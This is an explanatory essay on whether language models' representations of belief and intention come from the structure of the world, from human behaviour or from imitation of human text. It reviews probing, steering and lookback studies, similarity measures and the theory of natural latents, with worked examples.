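# Do AI models share concepts of belief and intention because of the world or because of human text?

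## The question and the three explanations

A false-belief task is a short story that psychologists use to test whether a person can keep track of what someone else believes. In the standard version, a girl called Sally puts her marble in a box and leaves the room. While she is away, another girl, Anne, moves the marble to a basket. Sally comes back for her marble, and the psychologist asks a child where Sally will look. The right answer is the box, because Sally still believes the marble is there.

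The psychologist Leslie (2000) explains that to give that answer, the child has to attribute to Sally a belief that the child thinks is false. Most four-year-olds can do this. The belief has to be false for the test to work, because if Anne had left the marble alone, a child who tracked only the marble would also have pointed to the right place. Bloom and German (2000) reason that a correct answer about a false belief shows that the child understands that Sally's state of mind, rather than the state of the world, causes her action. A wrong answer shows less, because the child may simply have failed to follow the two characters through the story.

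Sally's belief is what she takes to be true, which is that the marble is in the box. Her goal is to get the marble back, and her intention, or what she has settled on doing, is to open the box. Agency concepts are those that explain behaviour by what an agent believes, wants or intends. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how the philosopher Daniel Dennett turned these concepts into a method for predicting behaviour. Someone using the method treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. They then predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. The method is not restricted to human beings, but how far beyond them it works is an open question.

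Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people. Researchers who examine the internal activity of models from several developers have found information there about what the characters in a story believe and want. A representation is a pattern of activity that carries information the network can use. Separately trained systems converge when they represent the same things in matching ways, which is a stronger condition than carrying the same information. Two models may both carry the information that Sally thinks the marble is in the box, but organise it so differently that decoding one doesn't help a researcher decode the other.

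### From language models to minds in general

It is tempting to go from these findings to a conclusion about AI of every kind:

1. Many language models represent beliefs and intentions.
2. So beliefs and intentions are natural features of the world, which any good predictor will find.
3. So a very different AI, with another design and other training data, would have these concepts too.

People care about the third step because many instructions refer to states of mind. "Do not mislead the customer" is about what the customer will believe, and "do what I meant" is about an intention. A system can understand such an instruction only if it has the concept of belief or intention involved, and otherwise it could at best learn what obeying the instruction usually looks like.

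A partial match between concepts may not be enough either. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, gives the example of image classifiers, whose concepts can match human ones on ordinary photographs but not on altered ones. A classifier that labels a photograph of an apple "apple", as a person would, may confidently label it "toaster" after someone adds a pattern of noise that a person barely notices.

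The word "natural" in the second step needs some care. Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. For a realist, whether someone has a certain belief is an objective internal fact, like whether she has a certain virus. For an interpretationist, it is more like whether she has style or talent. The inference can work on either view, because it needs only that beliefs and goals are useful for prediction, whoever does the predicting. A commenter on the post *Agency is not a natural kind* proposed a similar standard, saying that on the philosopher Quine's view, a concept that is useful in science is as much a natural kind as other concepts in biology. But a concept can meet this standard by working well for a limited range of creatures, and the third step requires more than that.

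### Two hypotheses about shared concepts

The best-developed case for the second step is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed. An abstraction is a summary that throws away most of the detail of a system and keeps what is needed to predict something about it. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, yet to know how it will turn its neighbour one needs a single number, its angle of rotation. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, another forum post, splits the hypothesis into three sub-claims:

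- The physical world abstracts well: the information about a system that is relevant far away from it is much smaller than the system itself.
- Human beings use these summaries in everyday thought and language.
- Other minds, with a wide variety of designs, converge on the same summaries.

In Sally's case, the idea is that an observer can predict which container she will open while ignoring nearly everything about her brain. The observer only needs to know that she wants the marble and last saw it in the box. Wentworth's formal version of such a summary is the natural latent, a hidden variable that makes the parts of a system independent of one another and can be recovered from any single part. Evidence from language models bears mostly on the third sub-claim, and these models are a narrow sample of possible minds.

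The third step of the inference also leaves out a condition. As *Abstractions are not Natural* points out, the hypothesis is about systems that encounter similar data. An inhabitant of North Sentinel Island who has no concept of a laptop is not evidence against it, because he has never come across one. He would be evidence against it if he moved to the city, worked on a laptop ten hours a day and still lacked the concept. A very different AI may well have very different data, so one would first have to show that its data contain agents whose behavior can be predicted better by using beliefs and goals.

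Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a similar claim about neural networks in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks with different training objectives, data and media are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, because images and text are both projections of the same world.

Their test used Wikipedia images with captions and measured how often a vision model and a language model picked the same items as nearest neighbours. The overlap was greater for stronger language models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Later work has weakened the finding. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched among 15 million items instead of 1,024 and saw the overlap for one pair of models fall from 0.135 to 0.008. The remaining agreement was about broad categories. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the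 Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for the similarity that large networks show by chance. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry then disappeared, but the models still agreed about which items lie near one another.

All of this concerns pictures and captions rather than beliefs like Sally's. Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey a thought like "I believe in the freedom of speech", and accept that two models cannot converge on information that only one of them receives.

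*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a strong reading of the hypothesis, that models recover the structure of reality itself, from a modest one, that they converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. The modest reading is easier to defend. It is also less ambitious for a language model, whose observations come from people writing.

### How a concept of belief gets into a model

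There are two causal paths to consider:

world → model

world → human minds → text → model

On the first path, the model's data contain the behaviour of agents, and the model comes to represent beliefs and goals because they are an efficient way to predict that behaviour. On the second, people living among other people developed these concepts and used them in their writing, and the model learned them from that writing. A network that watches the world through a camera could follow the first path without the second, but a language model trained only on text cannot, because everything it learns about the world comes through people.

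Statisticians call this problem confounding by a common cause. When two things agree because a third produced them both, their agreement tells us little about anything else. If five newspapers take a story from the same news agency, the reader has only one independent report. Developers train their models separately, but on heavily overlapping collections of human writing, so the models may agree about Sally because the people who wrote those texts already agreed about her.

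Besides text, nearly all of these models share a network design, the transformer, and the design alone makes them resemble each other. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that models with random weights, before any training, scored 0.864 on a standard measure of similarity, against 0.612 for trained ones. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three models of one architectural family resembled each other more than any of them resembled a model of another family, although a second measure did not separate the two groups. Training data also has an effect. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that correlations between language models and human brain scans were specific to models trained on human language. These studies measure overall similarity and provide no direct evidence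 about beliefs, but they show that two models can have much in common for reasons other than the world.

### Why "human text" is two explanations

Human text contains our vocabulary for minds, such as "she thought" and "he wanted", and the theory of other people that goes with it. It also records what people do. If every mental-state word were deleted from a library, the people in its stories would still go back to where they left their things. A person with beliefs and aims also chose each word that a model has to predict, so the model is predicting real agents even where the text never mentions a mind. Discussions of the subject usually don't separate the vocabulary from the behavior when they ask whether models found agency concepts in reality or copied them from us.

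So there are three explanations of why language models share agency concepts:

- The world-structure explanation: these concepts are the efficient way to predict agents of any kind.
- The human-behaviour explanation: people wrote the text, and these concepts predict people well. Nothing follows for other kinds of agent.
- The imitation explanation: human text already contains the vocabulary and the theory of mind that people use, and models pick them up from there.

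Dennett's thought experiment about Martians falls near the boundary between the first two explanations. In *The intentional stance*, he imagines Martians who can predict the whole future of the human race from physics and never treat anyone as having beliefs. Dennett holds that they would be missing something perfectly objective: patterns in human behaviour that one can describe only in terms of beliefs and desires. If he is right, the patterns are real, and a model that represents them has learned something true about people. That would still leave open whether the same concepts would help with an octopus, a company or an unfamiliar AI.

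The explanations come apart once one looks beyond language models. The table gives what each, taken alone, would lead one to expect.

| Explanation | Model trained on human text | Network that watches people and reads nothing | Network that watches only artificial agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World structure | agency concepts | agency concepts | agency concepts |
| Human behaviour | agency concepts | agency concepts | no reason to expect them |
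| Imitation | agency concepts | no reason to expect them | no reason to expect them |

The usual contrast between the world and human text omits the human-behaviour explanation. Suppose a network trained only on silent video of people turned out to represent their beliefs. This would be strong evidence against imitation, but it wouldn't show that the structure of the world was responsible, because the human-behaviour explanation would fit the result equally well.

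### How much the agreement is worth

Call the observation E: language models from different developers all represent beliefs and intentions. How far E should shift someone from imitation towards world structure depends on the likelihood ratio,

P(E | world structure) / P(E | imitation)

which is how probable E would be if the first explanation were true, divided by how probable it would be if the second were. Bayes' rule says to multiply one's earlier odds by this number.

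Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of finding concepts of belief and intention in AI models is 0.95 if the concepts come from the structure of the world and 0.90 if they come from human text. Both probabilities should be high, because a model would show these concepts whether it found them because they are efficient or absorbed them from novels and court reports. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so finding the concepts would raise the probability of world structure from 50% to only a little over 51% for someone who began at even odds. Finding that the models lacked these concepts would have been more informative, because the ratio would have been 0.05/0.10 and the odds would have halved.

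Adding more language models does not help much. Ten independent observations of this strength would bring the odds to about 1.7 to 1, but ten models with overlapping training text are far from independent. A single observation with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.05, also invented numbers, would move even odds to ten to one. To find one, researchers have to look at systems that never learned from human text, because the imitation explanation makes agency concepts improbable only in those systems.

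Each explanation can be partly true, although the ratio compares them as rivals. A model might get its rough idea of a goal from regularities that all agents share, and its finer sense of what people want from human behaviour in particular. The mixture can also differ between concepts. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* includes a guess about which categories visiting aliens would have. It lists "agents", liquids and containers for any aliens that live at our scale and act in similar environments, and adds promises, money and smiles for aliens that study Earth or train on human data.

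Goals and beliefs may differ in the same way. Knowing that a bacterium swims towards sugar, or that a chess program plays towards checkmate, helps an observer predict what it will do. Tracking beliefs is useful in fewer cases. A chess program has full information about the board, so an observer who already tracks the board gains nothing by also tracking the program's beliefs about it. Tracking beliefs separately helps only when an agent can miss something and keep acting on what it last saw, as Sally does when she opens the box.

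## What language models represent about beliefs and goals, and how far they agree

A language model that answers "the box" may have worked out what Sally believes, or its training text may have included the same puzzle many times. Researchers can't tell which from the answer alone, but with access to the model's internals they can test whether its internal activity carries information about Sally's belief and whether its answer depends on that activity.

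### A probing experiment, step by step

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) ran both tests on Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, two open models that are small and old by 2026 standards. They used stories from a test set called BigToM. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other.

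The researchers add a statement about the pitcher to each version. They separately label whether it is true according to Noor and according to a reader who knows everything that happened.

| Version | Statement | True for Noor | True for the reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | no |
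| Noor doesn't see it | The pitcher contains almond milk | no | yes |
| Noor doesn't see it | The pitcher contains oat milk | yes | no |

The model processes the story and the statement, with no question attached. At the last word, the researchers record the activity of each attention head, a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones. For every head they train a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes

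p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the head's activity (a list of numbers), w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The output p is the estimated probability that the statement is true for Noor. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels, and the researchers then check the probe on examples outside its training set. They train another probe in the same way for the reader's label.

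Many attention heads gave accurate estimates of the reader's label. Most heads did no better than chance on Noor's label, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

The table shows why Noor's label is harder to predict than the reader's. The reader's label depends only on the statement, since "almond milk" is true in both versions. Noor's label depends on both the statement and whether she saw the swap, because seeing it changes which statement she believes. No weighted sum of those two facts gives the right label in all four rows, so a linear probe can't get the answer from the separate facts. A classifier this simple is useful because, if it succeeds, the network has already combined them.

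A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, Zhu and colleagues shifted the activity of the most informative attention heads along a chosen direction while the model answered a question about a story. The most effective direction came from a probe trained on all four combinations of the two labels, and it pointed towards "true for the character, false for the reader". They also tried random directions as a control.

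| Model | Direction | Correct when the character sees the change | Correct when she doesn't | Correct on both versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | belief | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B | random | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-7B | belief | 63% | 74% | 38% |

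The last column, the share of stories with both versions right, matters most. An intervention that merely made the model say "she doesn't know" more often would improve its answers on false beliefs but worsen its answers on true ones. For Mistral this share nearly doubled, which is good evidence that the direction affects how the model handles beliefs. For DeepSeek it barely changed, and the random direction did slightly better, so the intervention seems mostly to have changed which answer the model favoured.

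Zhu and colleagues also applied the direction they had found with belief questions to other tasks. On questions about what the character would do next, Mistral's score on both versions rose from 26% to 33%, and DeepSeek's from 31% to 37%. When the model had to infer a belief from an action, Mistral's score rose from 16% to 22%, while DeepSeek's fell from 29% to 28%. So the same direction has a modest effect across tasks that involve belief.

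There is much less evidence about goals. BigToM states the character's desire outright (Noor "wants to make a delicious cappuccino"), so the model never has to infer it. Zhu and colleagues found that the words describing desires were among those that most affected activity along the belief directions, as were the words about the change and about whether the character noticed it. This shows that the network uses information about the desire somewhere, but not that it has a general representation of goals.

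### Model size and the wording of the prompt

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) probed two families of open models, Pythia and Llama-2, in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Probes recovered characters' beliefs more accurately from larger models and from models that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further to follow instructions. But even the smallest Pythia model accurately represented the knowledgeable reader's perspective, as Nguyen (2025) notes in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*.

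The trend with size is consistent with every explanation of where the concept comes from, because larger models both predict what agents do better and learn more from human text.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes these results as showing that the representation of the reader's perspective was fairly stable, while that of other people's beliefs changed with the prompt's wording, even when the change should have made no difference. When rewording a prompt lowers a probe's accuracy, the network has either lost the information or now holds it in a form that a linear probe can't use. In both cases, the model lacks a single, stable representation of belief that it applies to any story. Steering, which shifts a model's activity, can partly make up for this. A workshop paper by the same team, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024), reports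 that steering improved a model's reasoning about minds without any trained probe.

A model's concepts of different mental states may also differ in how stable they are. In a 2026 study of GPT-4o, the model's inferences about beliefs correlated well across two settings (r = 0.78), but its inferences about other mental states correlated only weakly (r = 0.39 and 0.18). For beliefs, one setting accounted for about 61% of the variation in the other, compared with 15% and 3% for the other mental states. These results concern the model's answers, not its internal activity, but they are evidence against assuming that a model has either all agency concepts or none, so finding a stable representation of belief would be a poor reason to assume an equally stable one of intention.

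### How a model looks up what a character knows

A probe can show where a network holds information, but it reveals little about how the information got there. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, tried to reconstruct the whole procedure by which a model tracks beliefs, mainly in Llama-3-70B. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is asked what Bob believes the bottle or the cup contains. If Bob couldn't observe Carla, the right answer about the cup is "unknown".

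The procedure they found works rather like a cloakroom, where a ticket stands for a coat until somebody needs the coat:

1. The network gives each character, container and drink a tag that marks it as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are each first.
2. At the word "beer", it stores the tags for Bob and the bottle next to the tag for the drink.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, it copies their tags to the end of the prompt, finds the place in the story where the same two tags occur together, and retrieves the tag for the drink stored there.
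4. It uses the drink's tag to fetch the word "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. When the story says that Bob can observe Carla, the model uses another lookback to retrieve information about Carla, and it can then answer questions about what Bob knows about her cup.

They tested this account by copying activity from one run of the model into another. Suppose the original story mentions beer first and coffee second, and its right answer is "coffee". The researchers write a new story with different drinks and with the characters and containers in the opposite order, so that its right answer is "tea", the drink mentioned first. They then copy the activity at the last position from the new story into the original one. If that activity contains the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If it contains only a tag meaning "the first drink", the model should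 answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

When the researchers copied the activity from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". When they copied it from after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected if it had already retrieved the word. They ran each experiment on 80 pairs of stories. These results are stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the researchers' account predicted a specific wrong answer, and it is hard to see why a model that had only memorised such puzzles would give that answer.

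It is less clear that their finding is specifically about belief. No character in these stories holds a false belief, as Sally does, because nobody moves or replaces anything after a character has seen it. Bob either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it. The prompt also spells out the rules, including that a character forms a belief only by acting or by observing an action. A model could follow those rules by tracking which character goes with which contents, much as it could track which guest ordered which dish.

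Prakash and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on BigToM, which includes false beliefs, and found a similar pattern, but they call this evidence preliminary. When the stories had three characters instead of two, none of their three models reliably answered the questions that depended on who could see whom.

Two papers from July 2026 also suggest that models handle beliefs with general machinery. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) attributes the separation of belief from reality to how the network routes information, rather than to a separate store for beliefs. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) proposes a single router for many "mental spaces". If the same machinery serves many purposes, finding it in several models would show that they track context in similar ways, but it would be much weaker evidence that they share a concept of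 belief.

### Agents in a grid

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) moved the test from stories to video. Its dataset, GridToM, pairs 1,296 short videos with written descriptions. Two coloured triangles move around a small grid with three rooms. In a typical video, the yellow triangle sees the white one enter the red room and then goes into the green room itself. The white triangle then moves to the purple room. The yellow triangle sees this move only if it has left its door open. The question is which room the yellow triangle believes the white one is in.

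Some models would have had perfect scores if they had been tested only on false-belief questions. With video and text together, GPT-4o answered every closed-door question correctly but only 6.2% of the open-door ones. Llama-3.3-70B, which received only the text, answered all of the closed-door questions correctly and none of the open-door ones. It gave the false-belief answer every time, even when the description said that the yellow triangle could see everything. Li and colleagues suspect that the models rely too heavily on patterns learned from false-belief tasks.

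Li and colleagues then probed two models that take video as input, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. Probes on many attention heads, from the middle layers to the last, classified accurately. Intervening along the probes' directions raised the share of scenes for which LLaVA-Next-Video answered both versions correctly from 0.8% to 22.0%, compared with 99.8% for people. Before the intervention, the model had got about half of the individual questions right. Because the two versions have opposite answers, it must have given the same answer to both nearly every time, so the door had almost no effect on its answers. After the intervention, the door had some effect.

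The figures for Qwen2-VL warrant more caution because they are inconsistent. The paper reports that, with the intervention, the model answers 60.4% of open-door questions and 97.4% of closed-door questions correctly. Those scores imply that it answers both versions correctly in at least 57.8% of pairs, but the paper reports 31.2%.

For the closed-door scenes, the probe's positive examples used video from the character's own viewpoint, with everything beyond the door masked, and its negative examples used the full view. The probe could therefore separate them by detecting the mask, without any information about belief.

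Both models probed in GridToM combine vision with a language model trained on human text, so GridToM is not evidence from a system that learned about agents only by watching them. Li and colleagues also probed LLaVA-Next-Video on MMToM-QA, a set of 600 questions about videos of people searching for things at home. Half of the questions concern goals, but the study used only those about beliefs.

### Carrying the same information and converging

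These experiments are evidence that several language models carry usable information about what characters know or believe, at least in short, simple stories. Showing that the models converge would take more evidence, because Zhu and colleagues trained separate probes for Mistral and DeepSeek, and both probes could succeed even if the two models represent belief differently.

Prakash and colleagues come closer to showing convergence. They repeated their main Llama-3-70B experiments on Llama-3.1-405B, from the same developer, and on Qwen2.5-14B, from a different one. All three models appeared to use the same procedure of tags and lookbacks, which is stronger evidence of convergence than successful probes on all three would be.

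But the researchers chose these three models from 15 because only they scored above 80% on the task both with and without sentences about who could see whom. The results therefore don't show how common the procedure is among models in general. To limit computation, the researchers ran the experiments that locate the information in particular subspaces (sets of directions within the network's activity) on only one of the three. So although the procedure looks the same, they didn't compare how the three models represent the information.

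Even a single model doesn't always represent the same kind of information in the same way. Prakash and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B held a tag with the same role in significantly different subspaces for the BigToM stories and for their own, so no fixed "belief direction" served both sets. Researchers comparing two models should therefore first check how consistent a single model's representations are across different sets of stories. If consistency is low, a mismatch between models is weak evidence that they differ, and a match found with one set of stories may disappear with another.

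None of these experiments matched belief or goal directions across models. The researchers trained probes and copied activity within one model at a time. Their results are evidence that the models share information and, in one case, a procedure, but they don't establish whether the models converge on a representation of belief in the strict sense.

### What a similarity score measures

The activity inside two networks can't be compared number by number, because the seventh number in one model doesn't correspond to the seventh in another, and the two models may use different quantities of numbers. Similarity measures instead compare how the items in a set relate to one another within each model.

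Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does this with whole tables of similarities. Let X and Y hold the activity of two models, with one row for each story and every column shifted so that its average is zero. Then K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ record how similar each model makes every pair of stories, and

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

The numerator multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator corrects for the tables' overall size. A score of 1 means the tables are identical apart from scale, and a score of 0 means they have no similarity by this measure.

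Nearest-neighbour overlap, the measure Huh and colleagues used for pictures and captions, uses only the part of each table that shows which stories lie closest to each other.

Both measures can mislead when the question is about belief. Sally's story has four versions, since the marble can be in the box or the basket and Sally can believe it is in either. Suppose each model represents a version with just two numbers, one for where the marble is and one for where Sally thinks it is, each positive for the box and negative for the basket.

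- Model A uses 3 or −3 for the marble and 1 or −1 for the belief.
- Model B uses 3 or −3 for the marble and always 0 for the belief.
- Model C uses 1 or −1 for the marble and 3 or −3 for the belief.

| Models compared | Can a probe find the belief in both? | CKA | Nearest-neighbour overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | no | 0.99 | 100% |
| A and C | yes | 0.22 | 0% |

Models A and B look almost identical, even though B contains no information about what Sally believes. Both place stories close together when the marble is in the same container, and this dominates the score. A probe would find Sally's belief without error in either A or C, yet these two models look very different. Real networks use thousands of numbers, and a character's belief is only a small part of what they represent about a story, so an overall similarity score could easily miss it.

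One remedy is to keep the world fixed and vary only the belief. A researcher could subtract each model's activity on one version of Noor's story from its activity on the other, repeat this for many stories, and use CKA to compare how the two models arrange these differences. The differences would still partly reflect the changed wording, so the researcher would also need pairs of stories in which the same words change but nobody's belief does.

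Another approach is to learn a translation between the two models' activity, then check whether a belief probe trained on one model works on the other's translated activity. Researchers should learn the translation from text unrelated to the test stories, because a flexible translation fitted to those stories could align the two models whenever both carry the belief information. The test would then show only that each model can be probed successfully for beliefs.

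### Similarity from chance and from shared design

Large networks can get a high score by chance, especially when researchers compare thousands of numbers per story over only a few hundred stories. Researchers usually check for this by shuffling the stories in one model, so that Sally's story in the first model is paired with, say, a story about a barista in the second, and recomputing the score many times. They count as agreement only the amount by which the score for the true pairing exceeds the scores for the shuffled ones.

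Gröger and colleagues published their correction for chance in February 2026, and a reply followed in October, so it is still unclear how much similarity remains after the correction. The answer will matter less for belief than for the general hypothesis, because they compared overall similarity. Models A and B show that two models can agree completely about neighbours when only one of them represents the belief.

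Shuffling doesn't remove the influence of shared design. Two untrained transformers may represent similar sentences similarly because the sentences share words, and they would then score above the shuffled pairings without having learned anything. This effect can be large. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, the untrained models scored higher than the trained ones, so by that measure the trained models' similarity is no evidence that training made them more alike.

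The trained models may still have learned something in common. Untrained networks may be similar because they treat the input simply, and training may replace that similarity with a more interesting one. To find out, researchers need a test on which untrained networks do badly. Probing for Noor's belief is a reasonable candidate, since a network has to combine two facts to get it right. If a probe could also find her belief in a network with random weights, finding it in a trained network would be much weaker evidence of learning.

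### What the experimenter supplies

People also chose the labels for every probe described above. If a researcher trains probes for "what Noor believes" on ten models, each probe can succeed or fail, but none can show whether a model sorts the stories by some other concept. Ten successes would look like agreement among the models about belief, but part of that agreement would come from using the same labels ten times.

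The simplest check is a control task, which trains the probe on arbitrary labels. If the probe learns those as well as the real ones, its accuracy reflects its own flexibility and not what the network represents. Bortoletto and colleagues used control tasks and concluded that the belief representations had real structure and weren't just a by-product of bigger models having more dimensions. The random directions in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues serve as a similar control for interventions, because they show that disturbing the same heads in an arbitrary direction isn't enough to change the answers.

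These controls show that the network contains something that fits the labels, but not that "belief" is the best name for it. In Noor's story, she always believes the pitcher contains what she last saw there, so a probe for her belief is equally a probe for what she last saw. The interventions can't separate the two either. Stories in which her belief differs from what she last saw could separate them. For example, someone might tell Noor about the swap, she might notice that the milk smells of almonds, or she might forget which carton she used. If a probe trained on the original stories still correctly identified her belief in these new ones, the case for calling it a belief probe would be much stronger.

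A researcher can also start without labels, by finding the main ways a network's activity varies across many stories and then checking whether any of them corresponds to belief. The network might turn out to organise the stories by what each character last saw. That would predict where Sally will look just as well as a concept of belief would, and it would fail only in stories where people learn things in other ways.

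## When a belief or a goal is a natural latent

A researcher who probes a network for beliefs has to choose the label "belief" in advance. The theory of natural latents starts from the data instead. It gives conditions under which a hidden variable that one observer uses to explain the data is guaranteed to be recoverable from another observer's. If beliefs and goals met those conditions, we would have a reason, independent of anyone's labels, to expect different predictors to share them.

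### The two conditions

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider data with at least two observable parts, X₁ and X₂, such as two stretches of a person's behaviour or two regions of a gas. A latent, Λ, is a variable that the observer doesn't see but uses to explain the parts. It is natural if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that the parts are independent once the latent is known:

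P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

The second is redundancy, which means that either part is enough to work out the latent:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in either region, and once the observer knows that reading, she can learn nothing more about one region from the motion of the molecules in the other.

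Each condition is easy to meet alone. A complete copy of X₁ mediates, because someone who has it can learn nothing more about X₂ from X₁. A constant, such as the number 7, is redundant, because nobody needs data to work it out. Mediation requires the latent to include everything the parts share, and redundancy requires it to include nothing else.

Most interesting latents meet the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits. A yes-or-no question has an uncertainty of 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 bits when the answer is certain. Redundancy holds to within ε if the uncertainty that remains about the latent after seeing either part is at most ε:

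H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

The error in mediation is the amount of information that the parts still share after the latent is known.

In a weaker, "stochastic" version of the theory, the parts must give the same information about the latent but needn't determine its value. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a latent of the weaker kind exists, one of the stronger kind exists too, with a comparable error. The forum post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof, but one step was invalid, and a new proof followed a year later.

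### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose that two observers, Alice and Bob, explain the same two parts with different latents, Λ_A and Λ_B. The theorem assumes that each latent mediates, and that Alice and Bob make the same predictions:

P_A(X₁, X₂) = P_B(X₁, X₂)

Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure of this if and only if her latent is natural.

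Being natural is enough, as a short argument shows. Suppose Alice's latent is either "left" or "right", and some value of Bob's latent leaves both possible. Given that value, the two parts X₁ and X₂ are independent, so X₁ would sometimes indicate left while X₂ indicated right. But Alice's latent is redundant, so in her model the two parts always indicate the same value. Bob's model makes the same predictions as hers, so the parts must always match in his model too. Bob's latent must therefore determine whether Alice's is left or right.

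The converse depends on Bob being free to use a complete recording of X₁ as his latent, which he can do because it mediates between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent must be a function of every latent Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁ alone. By the same reasoning, it must be a function of X₂ alone, so it is redundant. Another forum post, *Minimal motivation of natural latents*, extends this argument to data with many parts.

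If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so they carry the same information. If only Alice's is natural, the theorem guarantees only that the information in hers can be computed from Bob's. For example, someone could compute the answer "left" or "right" from Bob's recording of X₁. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe could read that answer from Bob's latent.

The guarantee also survives small errors. If Bob's latent mediates to within ε_med, and each part determines Alice's latent to within ε_red, then someone who knows Bob's latent is uncertain about Alice's by at most

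ε_med + 2ε_red

### A walker with a hidden goal

For example, suppose a walker in a long corridor has a goal at either the left end or the right end, with equal probability. Each step goes towards the goal with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1. An observer records the directions of 18 steps. X₁ is the first nine directions and X₂ is the last nine.

Mediation holds exactly. Once the observer knows the goal, the steps are independent, with known probabilities, so the first nine don't help her predict the last nine. Before she knows the goal, the first nine steps help a lot, because a walker who mostly went right in the first half will probably do so in the second.

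Redundancy holds approximately. The observer can guess the goal from either half by taking the direction of most of the steps. She is wrong only if at least five of the nine steps went the wrong way, which has probability

Σ C(9, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0009, summing over k = 5 to 9

This is about one walk in 1,100. The average uncertainty about the goal after seeing one half is about 0.0046 bits. So if another observer makes the same predictions using a different variable that mediates exactly, that variable leaves at most 0.0092 bits of the initial 1 bit of uncertainty about the goal.

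The result depends on having enough steps in each half:

| Steps in each half | Majority vote is wrong | Uncertainty about the goal after one half (bits) | Limit on the other observer's uncertainty (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.86% | 0.043 | 0.086 |
| 9 | 0.09% | 0.0046 | 0.0092 |

The walker has the same goal as before, but with one step in each half, the theorem guarantees almost nothing. So whether a goal is a natural latent depends partly on how much of the agent's behaviour the observer sees.

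Whether the goal mediates between the two halves of the walk also depends on how the observer describes the behaviour. If she recorded positions instead of directions, the goal would no longer mediate, because the first half would help her predict where the walker will be in the second even if she knew the goal. A walker heading right who makes no wrong steps begins the second half nine places to the right of the starting point, whereas one who makes two wrong steps begins it only five places to the right.

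A goal with clearly separate options is a better candidate for a natural latent than a slight preference. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Their latent is whichever side comes up more often in a batch of 1,000 flips, and a second batch of 1,000 leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. That is more than ten times the walker's figure after nine steps. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair, because the two batches can easily favor different sides. A person's slight preference for going left would be just as hard to infer from their behavior.

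### When the goal changes

Now suppose that, with probability 0.1, the walker switches to the opposite goal at the midpoint. Each half still reveals the walker's goal at the time. The first goal still mediates, because the two halves are connected only through it. But redundancy fails, because the observer can no longer read the first goal reliably from the second half. If she tries, she will be wrong about 10% of the time, and her uncertainty will be about 0.47 bits instead of 0.0046.

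No other choice of latent avoids the problem. Each of the two goals mediates, so by the theorem any variable that each half reveals on its own must be a function of the first goal and also of the second. All four combinations of goals occur, so only a constant meets both requirements. But a constant doesn't mediate, because the two halves still tend to go in the same direction.

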